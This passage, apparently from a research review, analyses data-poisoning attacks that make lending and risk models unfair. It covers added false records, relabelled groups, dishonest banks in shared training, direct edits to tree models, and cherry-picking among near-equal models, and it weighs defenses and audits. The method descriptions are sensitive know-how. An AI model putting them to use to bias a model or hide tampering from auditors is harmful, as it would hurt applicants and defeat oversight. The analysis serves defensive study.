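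P(Y) × P(S | Y) × P(X₁ | Y) × … × P(X_K | Y).

The model predicts whichever outcome has the larger product. In the proof, the attacker adds records in which every man repaid and every woman defaulted, fills in all their other traits at random, and keeps the total numbers of repayments and defaults equal. As these records accumulate, income and payment history gradually stop predicting repayment, while the link between sex and repayment grows without limit until it outweighs everything else.

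In a small example that shows the two effects working together, the records cover 200 men and 200 women, and half of each group repaid. A good payment history appears in 80 percent of the records of people who repaid and 20 percent of the records of people who defaulted. For a woman with a good history, the model takes each of her two traits, sex and payment history, and divides how common it is among people who repaid by how common it is among people who defaulted. It approves her if the product of the two ratios is above 1.

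| False records added | Ratio for being a woman | Ratio for a good history | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | Approve |
| 200 | 0.50 | 2.33 | 1.17 | Approve |
| 400 | 0.33 | 1.86 | 0.62 | Refuse |

The decision flips at 240 false records, or 60 percent of the clean data. By the same arithmetic, the model then also approves every man with a bad history. Its accuracy on the genuine records drops from 80 to 50 percent, because a model that looks only at group membership is right exactly half the time when the two groups are the same size and repay equally often.

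The theorem assumes an unlimited budget. For limited budgets, Chan and Tong designed the Proportional Fairness Attack, which copies real records instead of inventing random ones. It trains a stand-in for the lender's model and finds members of the advantaged group whom the stand-in refuses and members of the disadvantaged group whom it approves. It adds copies of some of these records, labeled with the opposite decision, then retrains the stand-in and repeats the process until the budget runs out. At each step it estimates which group's records would widen the gap more. The researchers built 100 candidate sets of poisoned records this way and kept the one with the best score, which rewarded unfairness and penalized lost accuracy. Because the method needs no gradients, it also works on decision trees and on nearest-neighbor models, which classify a person by the most similar past cases.

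Chan and Tong compared this attack with earlier ones, using as many poisoned records as clean ones. The results for logistic regression are below, in percentage points. For random anchoring, an attack by Mehrabi and colleagues, Chan and Tong picked the candidate set that caused the most unfairness.

| Data | Random anchoring: rise in statistical parity difference | Random anchoring: accuracy lost | Proportional attack: rise in statistical parity difference | Proportional attack: accuracy lost |
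|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 37.2 | 6.5 | 78.2 | 23.5 |
| Drug use | 38.5 | 14.5 | 78.7 | 24.4 |
| COMPAS | 60.8 | 13.4 | 76.8 | 28.1 |

The newer attack is stronger, and it was the only one tested that had much effect on decision trees. On the German credit data, it raised a tree's statistical parity difference by 63.7 points, while random anchoring slightly lowered it. In four of the twelve combinations of dataset and model, the newer attack raised the equalized odds difference to its maximum of 1. But for logistic regression on German credit and COMPAS, the older attack produced more disparity for each point of accuracy lost.

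### Would the lender notice?

Chan and Tong present their attack as stealthy if nobody monitors fairness for the targeted group, and they say in their abstract that its effect on accuracy is similar to that of other attacks or only slightly worse. This is hard to accept at the budget in the table, where the attack lowered accuracy by at least 18.5 points in eleven of the twelve combinations. In the German test set of 200 people, a loss of 23.5 points means 47 more wrong decisions. About 70 percent of the people in that dataset have the same outcome, so a model that predicted that outcome for everyone would be right about 70 percent of the time. To do better than that after losing 23.5 points, the model would have had to start at nearly 94 percent, far above what models usually achieve on these records. A bank that compared the poisoned model's accuracy with that of last year's model would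 not use it.

The example of the 40 women explains the size of the loss. An attacker can start by changing decisions for people near the threshold, about half of whom would repay, so these changes correct nearly as many mistakes as they add. To widen the gap between two groups by 78 points, the attacker also has to change decisions for people whose records leave little doubt, and nearly all of those changes are mistakes. The number of mistakes therefore grows faster as the gap widens. A gap that large would also be obvious to anyone who compared the groups' selection rates, as New York's hiring audits require.

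Attackers can use less poison. On COMPAS, Solans and colleagues found a more modest effect on accuracy, and an attacker with full access to the model got steadily stronger results from more poison. An attacker who worked from a substitute model did well only up to about 20 percent poison. Above that, the results became erratic, and some models lost so much accuracy that a lender could easily have noticed. Even 10 percent is a lot in practice. A lender with 100,000 loan files would have to accept 10,000 false ones, each with a borrower and a repayment history. An outsider could hardly supply that many, though a data vendor or an employee with database access might.

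An attack on a narrow group needs much less poison. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network on the 1994 census file to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They used an algorithm to sort people into 100 clusters of similar records, then added false records to one cluster at a time, all with the same wrong label. In the worst-hit cluster, 48 false records lowered accuracy by 66.7 percentage points. The researchers divided the file's 48,843 rows into training, attack and test sets. If the three were of similar size, the false records equaled about 0.3 percent of the training set. Unlike a backdoor, this kind of poison needs no trigger in the application, because it acts on ordinary applications from people in the cluster.

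Accuracy in the five worst-hit clusters fell by an average of 36.7 points. With half as much poison per cluster member, accuracy for everyone outside the targeted cluster fell by an average of 1.4 points. This is more than the 0.8 points in the example of the 40 women, although the clusters are a much smaller part of the data. A careful lender could measure a drop of 1.4 points on a test set of many thousands, but would need an unpoisoned model for comparison. On a test set of 1,000, the accuracy of an unchanged model that is right 80 percent of the time varies by more than a point from one sample to the next.

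The largest figures warrant some caution because they come from the worst of many clusters, and each may depend on a few dozen people or fewer. When the researchers instead defined subgroups by education, race and sex, the worst drop was 46.7 points at one dose but only 25 points at double the dose. They attribute such reversals to quirks in how neural networks train. These subgroups were also generally harder to poison, with an average drop of 19.5 points in the five worst at the higher dose. For example, the model's accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4 to 76.7 percent when the attack used two false records for every real one in the subgroup. Harming a particular protected group is therefore harder than harming whatever group the model can easily separate from the rest.

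The amount of poisoned data needed to turn a model against a subgroup varies widely from one subgroup to another. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, collected 2,736 successful attacks on subgroups in the same census file and recorded how much poison each needed before a linear model misclassified at least half of the subgroup. Attacks tended to need less poison when a model that misclassified the subgroup would fit the clean data almost as well as one that didn't. The 40 women are a simple case of this, since the data supported approving them only by 24 to 16. Traits such as age or occupation predicted much less once the researchers looked beyond selected subgroups, so someone who wanted to protect the most exposed applicants could not simply list them in advance.

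Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text and found that models with more parameters were considerably more vulnerable. They attribute this to large models having room to memorize separate rules for small subgroups, including false rules. The experiments did not cover loan or hiring records, where many models are small, but they are relevant to employers who screen résumés with language models retrained on past hiring decisions.

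### What the attacker has to know

All these results depend on what the researchers allowed their attackers to know.

| Attack | Data available to the attacker | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Solans and colleagues, full access | The training data | Complete |
| Solans and colleagues, limited access | Other data of the same kind | None; logistic regression as a substitute |
| Mehrabi and colleagues, influence | The training data and the test data | The type of model and its loss |
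| Mehrabi and colleagues, anchoring | The training data | None needed to place the false records |
| Chan and Tong | The training data and an evaluation set | A stand-in of the same type |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Other data of the same kind | The type of model and its loss |

A bank's loan files are confidential, so an outsider is unlikely to have the training data. Similar data can be enough, and they are easier to find, for instance at a competitor or a credit bureau. To test how well their attack transfers to unfamiliar models, Solans and colleagues designed poisoned records against logistic regression and then trained five other types of model on them. The attack worked well on naive Bayes and two kinds of support vector machine (a model that looks for the widest gap between two classes). Decision trees and random forests also became less fair, but by a smaller amount. Trees divide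 people by a series of yes-or-no questions, so records that tilt logistic regression's straight boundary do not necessarily change a tree's decisions.

Jagielski and colleagues ran a similar check with image classifiers. When the attacker used the wrong type of network to find clusters, the average damage in the five worst clusters dropped from about 62 to 16 points. Chan and Tong's attack succeeded against four types of model, but the attacker knew the type each time. They leave to future work attacks that use a stand-in of a different type from the target, and attacks on models trained to be fair.

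An attacker who takes part in training doesn't have to guess what the model looks like. For example, several banks may train a shared model without exchanging their files. Each bank computes updates to the model's parameters and sends them to a central server. Every participant sees the current model and can send a harmful update directly, without adding fake borrowers to the data. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defense for such systems, cites an attack by Kasyap and colleagues that increased disparity by as much as 90 percent. This increase is relative, so it would turn a gap of 10 points into one of 19.

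### Old loans and uncertain sexes

Most of the evidence on lending comes from the German credit file, which has 1,000 records. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, traces the records to a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The records cover only people who received a loan, and whoever compiled the file included a larger share of bad loans than the bank had. The survey advises skepticism toward broad claims about the real world that are based on this file, the 1994 census file or COMPAS.

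The German file also combines sex and marital status in one variable. One of its codes covers both single men and women who were married, divorced or separated, so nobody can recover the sex of the borrowers. The original documentation wrongly assigned each code to one sex. Both Mehrabi and colleagues and Chan and Tong nevertheless measured unfairness between men and women in this file. A corrected version came out in 2019, but *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still sorts the borrowers into male and female by the old codes.

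Chan and Tong list about 30 percent of the records in this file as having the favorable outcome, but in the original file 30 percent is the share of bad credit risks. If they reversed the coding by accident, their "advantaged" group is the one with more bad loans. The size of the gap would stay the same, because a difference between two rates does not depend on which outcome counts as favorable. Their experiment still shows that poisoned data can widen the gap between two coded groups, but it provides very little evidence about how women would fare at a bank today.

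COMPAS has a different weakness. Its outcomes record whether police arrested someone again, which depends partly on where police patrol, so even the unpoisoned records may be biased by an unknown amount. An experiment can measure how much unfairness the poison adds relative to the recorded outcomes, but the amount may be larger or smaller relative to people's true chances of reoffending.

Real lenders have far more records than these benchmarks, which dilutes a fixed number of false ones, and they can check a suspicious loan against payments in their own accounts. But once the poisoned model refuses middle-income women, the lender gets no new repayments from them to outweigh the ten false defaults. If it retrains the model on the same file plus its newer loans, the model will keep refusing these women unless the lender approves some of them anyway to see whether they repay.

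## Do fairness safeguards make a model easier or harder to poison?

A lender that fears this kind of poisoning might train its model under a fairness constraint, a rule that excludes any model whose measured gap between groups is too wide. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that best fit the records D. Constrained training solves

minimize L(θ; D) subject to gap(θ; D) ≤ δ,

where the gap can be any of the fairness measures and δ is a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. If the best-fitting model has a gap of 25 points, the training algorithm must pass it over for a less accurate model with a narrower gap. A 5-point limit on the statistical parity difference would have excluded the poisoned model in the example of the 40 women, which approved 60 percent of men and 52 percent of women.

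But the lender calculates the gap from the same training file, using whatever group the file records for each person. If a model doesn't use sex as an input, the recorded sexes have no effect on ordinary training, but under a fairness constraint they help determine which models are allowed. An attacker can therefore also tamper with the recorded sexes, either to hide a real gap so that an unfair model passes or to create a false gap so that the algorithm "corrects" a fair model.

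### Changing only the recorded group

Suppose a lender has records on 1,000 people, of whom 600 men and 100 women repaid. The most accurate model approves 450 of these men and 50 of these women. Somebody then changes the recorded sex to male for 30 of the women who repaid but whom the model refuses.

| People who repaid | Recorded men approved | Recorded women approved | Equal opportunity difference |
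|---|---|---|---|
| True records | 450 of 600 (75%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 points |
| After 30 changes | 450 of 630 (71.4%) | 50 of 70 (71.4%) | 0 points |

The model makes the same decisions as before and is exactly as accurate. The constraint excluded it on the true records, but it passes on the altered ones, and the algorithm picks it because it is still the most accurate model. If the lender then checks fairness on the same altered file, the lender finds no gap, although the model still refuses half of the women who would repay.

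The example applies a result by Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, who calculated the smallest change that makes a given model look perfectly fair. Among people who repaid, let p be the number of men the model refuses and q the number it approves, and let r and s be the same numbers for women. The attacker needs

|ps − qr| / max(p + r, q + s)

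changes. Here that is |150 × 50 − 450 × 50| / 500 = 30. The attacker could also relabel approved men as women, but that would take 75 changes. Jo and colleagues prove that if the target is the single most accurate model, no other way of changing recorded outcomes and groups achieves the goal with fewer changes.

The number of changes needed to shrink the measured gap depends on the gap's size and on the number of qualified people in the smaller group. If the file had only 10 women who repaid, five of them approved, three changes would shrink the gap from 25 points to about 3.

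An attacker who wants some other model has to do more, first changing recorded outcomes until that model fits the data best and then changing recorded groups until it looks fair. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the whole training procedure and that the algorithm always finds the best model the constraint allows, which real training does only approximately.

### Adding records to a constrained model

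An attacker who can't edit the training data may still be able to add to it. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to do this. The first adds only genuine records, which the attacker selects from a pool. The second also flips the outcomes of some records in the pool, and the third changes one yes-or-no trait in each. In all three, the attacker starts with a fairness-constrained model trained on clean data, then repeatedly adds the record from the pool that would most increase a weighted mix of the model's errors and its group gap, adjusting the model after each addition.

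The table shows COMPAS results for Black and white defendants when the amount of poisoned data equaled 10 percent of the clean data. The attacks targeted only fairness. All figures are in percentage points, and the gaps were measured on unpoisoned test records.

| Measure under constraint | Tolerance | Gap without poison | Gap after adding selected genuine records | Gap after adding records with altered traits |
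|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds difference | 12 | 10.8 | 12.6 | 19.5 |
| Equalized odds difference | 5 | 8.2 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Statistical parity difference | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 24.6 |
| Statistical parity difference | 5 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 15.9 |

When the researchers tightened the limit on equalized odds, the genuine records widened the gap by about 10 points instead of 2. Tightening the limit on the statistical parity difference did not have this effect. At the tighter tolerance, the selected records lowered accuracy by 14.6 points in the model with the equalized odds limit and by only 1.8 points in the model with the statistical parity limit, although the second model was much less accurate to begin with.

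The unpoisoned model with the equalized odds constraint was right about 95 percent of the time, while ordinary models are right about two-thirds of the time on COMPAS. Its accuracy was so high because Van and colleagues first fitted a model to the whole file and took their clean and test data only from the 60 percent of records it fitted best. They put the other 40 percent, which were harder to predict, into the attacker's pool. Some of the "poison" was therefore ordinary data that the researchers had removed, and some of the damage may come from putting it back.

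They also didn't compare their models with an unconstrained one, so their results show the effect of tightening a constraint but not of adding one. Chang and colleagues made that comparison in 2020. According to Jo and colleagues, the 2020 study found that constrained models were less robust in both accuracy and fairness, and that poisoning could make them even more unfair than unconstrained models.

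### Can any training method resist?

These experiments tested particular algorithms. *On the Impossibility of Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) covers all algorithms, proving that none can guarantee a fair and accurate model if an adversary controls a fixed share of the data. In the paper's setup, each record has probability α of being selected for corruption. The adversary can't choose which records are selected but can replace them with anything. The adversary also has unlimited computing power and knows the clean data, the population they came from and the training algorithm, while the algorithm receives only the corrupted data.

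Let P₀ be the smaller group's share of the population and P₁ the larger group's. For every algorithm, there is a situation in which, at least half the time, the resulting model is both less accurate and less fair than another model that the algorithm could have chosen. The error rate is higher by at least the smaller of α/(1 − α) and 2P₀P₁, and the statistical parity difference is higher by at least

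min{ α / (2P₀P₁(1 − α)), 1 }.

The proof constructs two populations that need different models and shows how the adversary can make data from one look like data from the other. An algorithm that cannot tell them apart must do badly on at least one. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the number of corrupted records grows in proportion. Konstantinov and Lampert also prove a version in which the model's accuracy is the best possible and only its fairness suffers. A lender would find this kind of damage harder to notice.

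Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, calculated a related figure, the furthest that corruption can move a group's measured selection rate under a fixed model. If the group's share of the population is r, the limit is α/((1 − α)r + α). With 1 percent of the data corrupted, the two formulas give these results:

| Smaller group's share | Extra gap that no algorithm can rule out | Largest error in the smaller group's measured selection rate |
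|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 5.6 points | 9.2 points |
| 1% | 51 points | 50 points |

Small groups suffer most because the adversary can put all the false records into one group. If that group is half of the population, the false records are about 2 percent of its data. If it is 1 percent of the population, there can be as many false records as real ones.

The theorem describes a worst case, so it does not predict how much poisoning would harm a particular bank's model. The proof also requires the algorithm to choose from a specially built set of models. If that set included a model that approves everybody, the algorithm could always pick it and be perfectly fair, but that model would be useless to the lender.

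Blum and colleagues get more optimistic results by letting the lender randomize some decisions. Suppose a fair model approves 450 of 900 men and 50 of 100 women, and somebody adds ten false records of women whom the model refuses. The measured approval rate for women drops to 50 out of 110, or 45 percent. If the algorithm can only choose from a fixed list of models, the nearest one that meets the fairness constraint may be much worse. A lender that can randomize can keep the original model and approve each woman it refuses with probability 1/12. On average, this approves five of the 60 women recorded as refused, which makes the measured rates equal again and changes the decision for only about four real women.

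How well this works depends on the fairness criterion. If the lender requires equal selection rates, the loss of accuracy is at most proportional to α, the share of the data that is corrupted, which is as good as a lender without any fairness constraint can guarantee. If the lender requires equal opportunity, the loss can grow with √α, and Blum and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case. When α is 1 percent, √α is 10 percent, though the actual losses also depend on constant factors.

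Randomizing does not help under equalized odds, and corrupting a tiny share of the data can cause a large loss of accuracy. Suppose women make up 1 percent of a file and somebody adds a copy of every woman's record with the opposite outcome. Each woman now appears once as a repayer and once as a defaulter, so any model approves the same share of female repayers as of female defaulters. Equalized odds then requires the same for men, the other 99 percent of applicants, so a man who would repay has no better chance of a loan than a man who would default. Van and colleagues measured much larger accuracy losses on COMPAS under equalized odds, which is consistent with this ranking.

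These guarantees cover accuracy on real applicants, but the lender still measures fairness on the corrupted file. In the example with ten false records, the randomized model approves about 54 percent of real women and 50 percent of real men, a 4-point gap that the lender cannot see. The reply therefore addresses only the accuracy half of the impossibility result. Other researchers protect fairness as well by assuming a weaker adversary. Konstantinov and Lampert cite several methods that can recover a fair model if the adversary changes only the recorded groups.

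### Are unconstrained models safe?

The evidence conflicts on whether a fairness constraint is what makes a model vulnerable to poisoning. In *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, a master's thesis at UCLouvain in Belgium, Ruiz Guinazu (2026) tested the gradient attack by Solans and colleagues and the group-flipping attack on five public datasets. Neither attack had a statistically significant effect on plain logistic regression, so Ruiz Guinazu attributes the vulnerability entirely to the constraint, which would make the constraint a serious liability. But the attacks in the previous section seriously damaged models that had no constraint.

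| Study | Poison as a share of the clean data | Data | Measure of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz Guinazu | 1, 5 and 15% | Census, bank marketing, COMPAS, German credit, law school | Ranks of the gap, pooled across datasets |
| Solans and colleagues | Various, including more than 20% | Artificial data, COMPAS | Group disparities in each dataset |
| Chan and Tong | 100% | German credit, drug use, COMPAS | Rise in the gap in each dataset |
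| Jagielski and colleagues | Roughly 0.3% in the worst case | Census | Accuracy within one small cluster |

The group-flipping result follows from the design of the experiment. Plain logistic regression doesn't use the recorded group unless it is one of the model's inputs, so changing it otherwise cannot affect the model. The thesis reports identical accuracy and gaps with and without the attack, to four decimal places. This doesn't show how well the model would resist an attack that falsifies outcomes.

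The result for the gradient attack is harder to explain. Budget explains some of the contrast with Chan and Tong, but not why Solans and colleagues succeeded on COMPAS at budgets close to those in the thesis. How the thesis measured the damage probably matters more. It ranked the poisoning levels by the signed gap, which is positive when one group is ahead and negative when the other is. If the poison pushes the gap up in one dataset and down in another, the ranks can cancel out. Ranks also don't reflect the size of a change.

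The attack may also have been weaker than the original. According to the thesis, each run optimized a single poisoning point, which could make up 15 percent of a file only if it was copied many times. According to one passage, the plain model was not attacked at all, which contradicts the section that reports the null result. This evidence is too weak to show that unconstrained models are safe.

Ruiz Guinazu compared two constraints meant to equalize selection rates. One, by Zafar and colleagues, limits the covariance between a person's group and the model's raw score. The other limits the covariance between the group and the predicted probability. With 15 percent poison from the gradient attack, the average statistical parity difference under the first constraint rose from 7.4 to 21.5 points, with no loss of accuracy. Under the second, it stayed near 6 points, but accuracy fell, for example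 from about 80 to 73 percent on the law school data. A lender that monitored only accuracy would notice the drop in accuracy under the second constraint but miss the increased disparity under the first.

Group flipping did affect the second kind of model. It raised the average gap from 6.3 to 18.7 points at the strictest tolerance, but added only 4.4 points at the loosest. These figures may understate the attack, because the thesis describes a different rule for choosing whom to relabel than the one Jo and colleagues prove optimal. In the example of the 700 people who repaid, the thesis's rule would relabel 30 approved men as women, leaving a measured gap of 12 points instead of zero.

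Without poisoning, the plain model had an average gap of about 23.5 points. Both attacks therefore undid much of the constraints' benefit, but on average the poisoned models were still slightly fairer than a model that never had a constraint. This is a weaker criticism of constraints than the one in the thesis. But Chang and colleagues found that a poisoned constrained model can be worse than an unconstrained one, which suggests that lenders can't count on even this slight advantage. A lender that uses a constraint has good reason to check the resulting model on people whose group it has verified from a separate source.

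### Training shared among institutions

Checking the records becomes harder when several banks train a shared model without exchanging their files. A dishonest bank can train its copy to widen the gap between groups while keeping it about as accurate as the others. When the central server averages the banks' updates, part of that bias passes into the shared model. One published attack, EAB-FL, finds parameters that contribute little to accuracy and alters them to introduce the bias. A server that rejects updates only when they reduce accuracy would accept such updates.

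The defense in *Fairis* gives less weight to banks whose models are unfair. Each bank k reports Fₖ, the equal opportunity difference of its model on its own data, and gets the weight

ωₖ = (η − Fₖ) / Σⱼ(η − Fⱼ),

where η is a setting slightly above 1. With η = 1.01, two banks that report gaps of 20 points and one that reports 70 get weights of about 42, 42 and 16 percent. The server also caps the size of each update, since otherwise the dishonest bank could make up for its low weight by sending a larger change.

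The researchers simulated three banks and varied how hard the one dishonest bank pushed for unfairness. If the banks had been weighted equally, the dishonest one would have had 33.3 percent of the influence.

| Data | Strength of attack | Change in accuracy of the dishonest bank's model | Its weight under Fairis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit | 0.5 | 0.5 points | 19.8% |
| Taiwanese credit | 1 | 3.8 points | 15.2% |
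| Taiwanese credit | 2 | 11.1 points | 4.8% |
| German credit | 0.25 | 4.0 points | 32.4% |
| German credit | 1 | 7.0 points | 11.8% |
| German credit | 2 | 14.5 points | 0.5% |

On the Taiwanese data, which cover 30,000 credit card customers, the defense cut the attacker's weight by 41 to 54 percent, even when accuracy was little help in spotting the attack. The honest banks' models were still unfair. Under the strongest attack, their gaps stayed between 41 and 54 points with every averaging method tested. In a separate test with ten banks and no attacker, the average gap was 46.7 points with Fairis and 42.6 with ordinary averaging weighted by the size of each bank's data.

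On the German data, Fairis hardly reduced the weight of the one attacker that stayed within 4 points of normal accuracy. It worked well against stronger attacks, but a server could also have detected those from the loss of accuracy. Under the strongest attack, the honest banks' average gap was 36.4 points with Fairis, 39.0 with ordinary averaging and 33.3 with FairFed, an older fairness-based method. These figures are averages over only three runs on 1,000 borrowers, whom the researchers grouped by the unreliable code for sex and marital status.

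The defense depends on the dishonest bank's model being noticeably less fair than the honest banks' models. On the census data, the honest banks' models were already so unfair that Fairis gave the attacker slightly more than an equal share in every attack except the strongest.

It also assumes that a bank willing to sabotage the shared model will report its own unfairness truthfully. *Fairis* leaves false reports out of scope, and a digital signature would not prevent them, because it proves who sent a number but not that the number is correct. Even honest reports can mislead. Suppose one bank has 99 qualified male applicants and one qualified woman, and the model approves them all. Another bank has one qualified man and 99 qualified women, and the model refuses them all. Each bank truthfully reports a gap of zero between men and women, yet across the two banks 99 percent of qualified men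 and 1 percent of qualified women get a loan.

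## How can a finished model be changed so that only chosen people are affected?

Tampering through the training process usually changes many people's scores at once, but someone who can directly edit the numbers in a finished model can be far more selective. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) showed that a direct edit can reverse one person's decision without changing any other score in the developer's files. They compared direct edits with self-serving model choice, in which an operator picks a convenient model from thousands without editing it.

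### Two trees and four applicants

Many lending models combine decision trees. Each tree assigns an applicant to one of its end points, called leaves, and each leaf holds a number. The model adds the numbers from all the trees and converts the total into a probability.

Suppose a model has two trees, one with leaf values a₁ and a₂ and the other with leaf values b₁ and b₂. Someone raises a₁ by 1 and lowers b₂ by 1.

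| Applicant | Score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| A | a₁ + b₁ | +1 |
| B | a₁ + b₂ | +1 − 1 = 0 |
| C | a₂ + b₁ | 0 |

Only A's score changes. Raising a₁ alone would have helped B too, but the cut in b₂ cancels that.

The trick fails if there is a fourth applicant, D, who scores a₂ + b₂, because D's score falls by 1. No cleverer edit would help, since A's score always equals B's plus C's minus D's:

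(a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁) − (a₂ + b₂) = a₁ + b₁.

The editor can't change A's score in this model without also changing B's, C's or D's, so changing only A's score requires a bigger model. If a third tree put D in a leaf of their own, the editor could add 1 to that leaf and cancel D's loss.

Chou and colleagues prove a general version. Let φ(x) be a list that has a 1 for each leaf that person x lands in and a 0 for every other leaf. The model's prediction is

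f(x) = ψ(θ · φ(x)),

where θ holds the leaf values and ψ is a fixed rising curve that turns a total into a probability. Neural networks have the same form, with the outputs of the last hidden layer in place of the leaves. The theorem is that an editor can give any one scored person any prediction the curve allows, with all the others fixed, if and only if nobody's list is a combination of other people's lists. People with identical lists always move together.

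The proof also shows how to construct the edit from w, the part of A's list that is perpendicular to everyone else's. Adding a multiple of w to the leaf values changes only A's total, and adding Δw/‖w‖² changes it by Δ. With only A, B and C in the file, the edit that raises A's total by one point adds half a point each to a₁ and b₁ and subtracts half a point each from a₂ and b₂. Once D joins them, w is zero, so no edit to the leaf values can change A's total alone.

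The condition requires at least as many adjustable numbers as different records. A logistic regression on 20 facts has 21 adjustable numbers, so it fails the condition if the file holds more than 21 different records. A lender that uses such a model is therefore much better protected against this kind of edit than a lender that uses a tree-based model with thousands of leaves.

The theorem guarantees the edit's effect only on people the model has already scored. If D applies next month, after somebody has edited the model around A, B and C, D's score will be a point too low, and D may lose a loan because of a favor to A. Testing may not reveal such side effects. For neural networks, *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) proves that an insider's edit can, with high probability, leave the model's outputs unchanged even on a secret test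 set.

### Edits on real records

Chou and colleagues tried direct edits on COMPAS, the German credit file, the 1994 census file (known as Adult) and HELOC, a FICO file of about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines. They used 60 percent of each file for training, 20 percent for validation (comparing the models) and 20 percent for a final test. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If a model gives somebody an 80 percent chance of repaying and they repay, the squared error is 0.04.

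The researchers trained tree models with 72 different settings and kept those whose Brier score was at most 1 percent worse than that of a reference model (for example, 0.1616 instead of 0.1600). Among these models, they looked for one that met the theorem's condition. For each person in the validation set, they calculated the smallest edit that would push the prediction across the 50 percent threshold and on toward 10 or 90 percent, as far as the tolerance allowed. To confirm that the edits worked, they applied them for 40 randomly chosen people per dataset.

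| Data | People in validation set | Decisions an edit could reverse | People whose score could reach 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 2,000 | All | 99.9% |
| COMPAS | 1,055 | All | 91% |
| Adult | 9,768 | All but one | 99.9% |
| German credit | 200 | All | 30% |

The one exception in Adult was a person whose list was a combination of other people's. The German figure is lower because each person makes up a larger share of the average error. If y is the outcome and an edit moves one of n people from p to p′, the Brier score changes by

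[(p′ − y)² − (p − y)²] / n.

Suppose the model and the reference model both have a Brier score of 0.16. With 200 people, the sum of their squared errors can rise by 0.0016 × 200 = 0.32 within the tolerance. Moving one person just across the threshold adds at most about 0.25, so any single reversal of this kind is within the limit. Lowering the predicted chance of repayment from 80 percent to 10 percent for someone who repaid adds 0.81 − 0.04 = 0.77, which exceeds it. With 2,000 people the limit is 3.2, enough for that larger change or for at least a dozen moves just across the threshold. If the model was wrong about someone, reversing the decision improves its score.

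A bigger test set makes a single reversal easier to hide, even though it makes most measurements more reliable. By the same arithmetic, the tolerance would start to protect people in the test set only if there were fewer than about 160 of them. It doesn't protect anyone outside the set, which includes every new applicant, because their outcomes aren't known yet.

These results are for an editor who could also choose which model to edit. The COMPAS model had 24,000 trees and 616,100 leaves, for a dataset of 5,278 defendants. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that such implausibly large models could give the editor away to anyone who sees them. Even with that many trees, the roughly 4,200 people in the COMPAS training and validation sets fell into only 2,164 groups whose members had identical lists, so an edit aimed at one defendant would often have affected someone else too. In the HELOC, Adult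 and German datasets, nearly everyone had a unique list.

### Choosing a model instead of editing one

An edited model no longer matches the code and data that supposedly produced it. Self-serving model choice avoids this mismatch, because the operator builds several models from the stated code and genuine records, then picks one that gives the wanted result. Software that automates model building makes this search quick. The operator hides only the search and the rejected models, which *X-Hacking* (2024), a paper on searching for models that yield a convenient explanation, calls "lying through omission". Someone could also have arrived at the same model innocently.

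To measure how much a search could achieve, Chou and colleagues first simulated an honest analyst, who tried 30 random configurations for each of five types of model, each with four ways of adjusting the probabilities. From these 600 candidates and a sixth type of model that comes already trained on other tables, the analyst kept the one with the best Brier score. The simulated manipulator tried 450 configurations for each of the five types and more random seeds, for a total of 2,398 to 2,782 fits per dataset. For each person in the test set, the researchers checked whether any of the manipulator's models reversed the honest analyst's decision and had nearly as good a Brier score.

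The table gives the share of people for whom such a model existed, with the number of models within the tolerance in parentheses.

| Data | People tested | 0.1% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 1,899 | 0% (0) | 12.8% (56) | 61.9% (1,972) |
| COMPAS | 563 | 25.4% (30) | 38.4% (275) | 75.8% (1,405) |
| Adult | 9,761 | 1.7% (8) | 4.6% (90) | 18.3% (700) |
| German credit | 200 | 41.5% (12) | 48.5% (26) | 68.5% (294) |

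Choosing a model is much less powerful than editing one. At the 1 percent tolerance, a search through more than 2,000 fitted models could not change the decisions for 95 percent of the people in the Adult dataset. But in the German dataset, 12 models practically tied with the best one were enough to reverse decisions for 83 of 200 applicants.

The 1 percent column may understate the danger for lenders with little data. On a validation set of 200 people, chance alone can easily change a Brier score by several percent, so a small lender would have trouble showing that a model scoring 5 percent worse than the best was really worse. At a 5 percent tolerance, the manipulator could reverse decisions for over two-thirds of the German applicants.

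The manipulator's models then had to pass more checks. Their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, had to be close to the best model's. Their probabilities had to match the outcomes on average and be neither too extreme nor too moderate. Where the file recorded protected groups, the impact ratio could not be significantly worse than the honest analyst's.

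| Data | Reversible, Brier score only | Reversible, all checks |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

When the researchers dropped the ranking check and kept the others, the share rose by 3.4 points in HELOC and 1.2 points in Adult, which cancels almost all of the improvement in both. In Adult, therefore, checking the impact ratio protected almost nobody from an individual reversal.

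### Where honest selection ends

Developers routinely train several models and keep one, so comparing models is not in itself misconduct. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) welcome the freedom to choose among models because it lets developers reduce discrimination without losing accuracy, but they warn that it could also mask intentional discrimination. They cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim's argument that nobody is entitled to one model over an equally accurate alternative. On this view, if a firm picks the less discriminatory of two such models, people who would have done better under the other have no claim against it.

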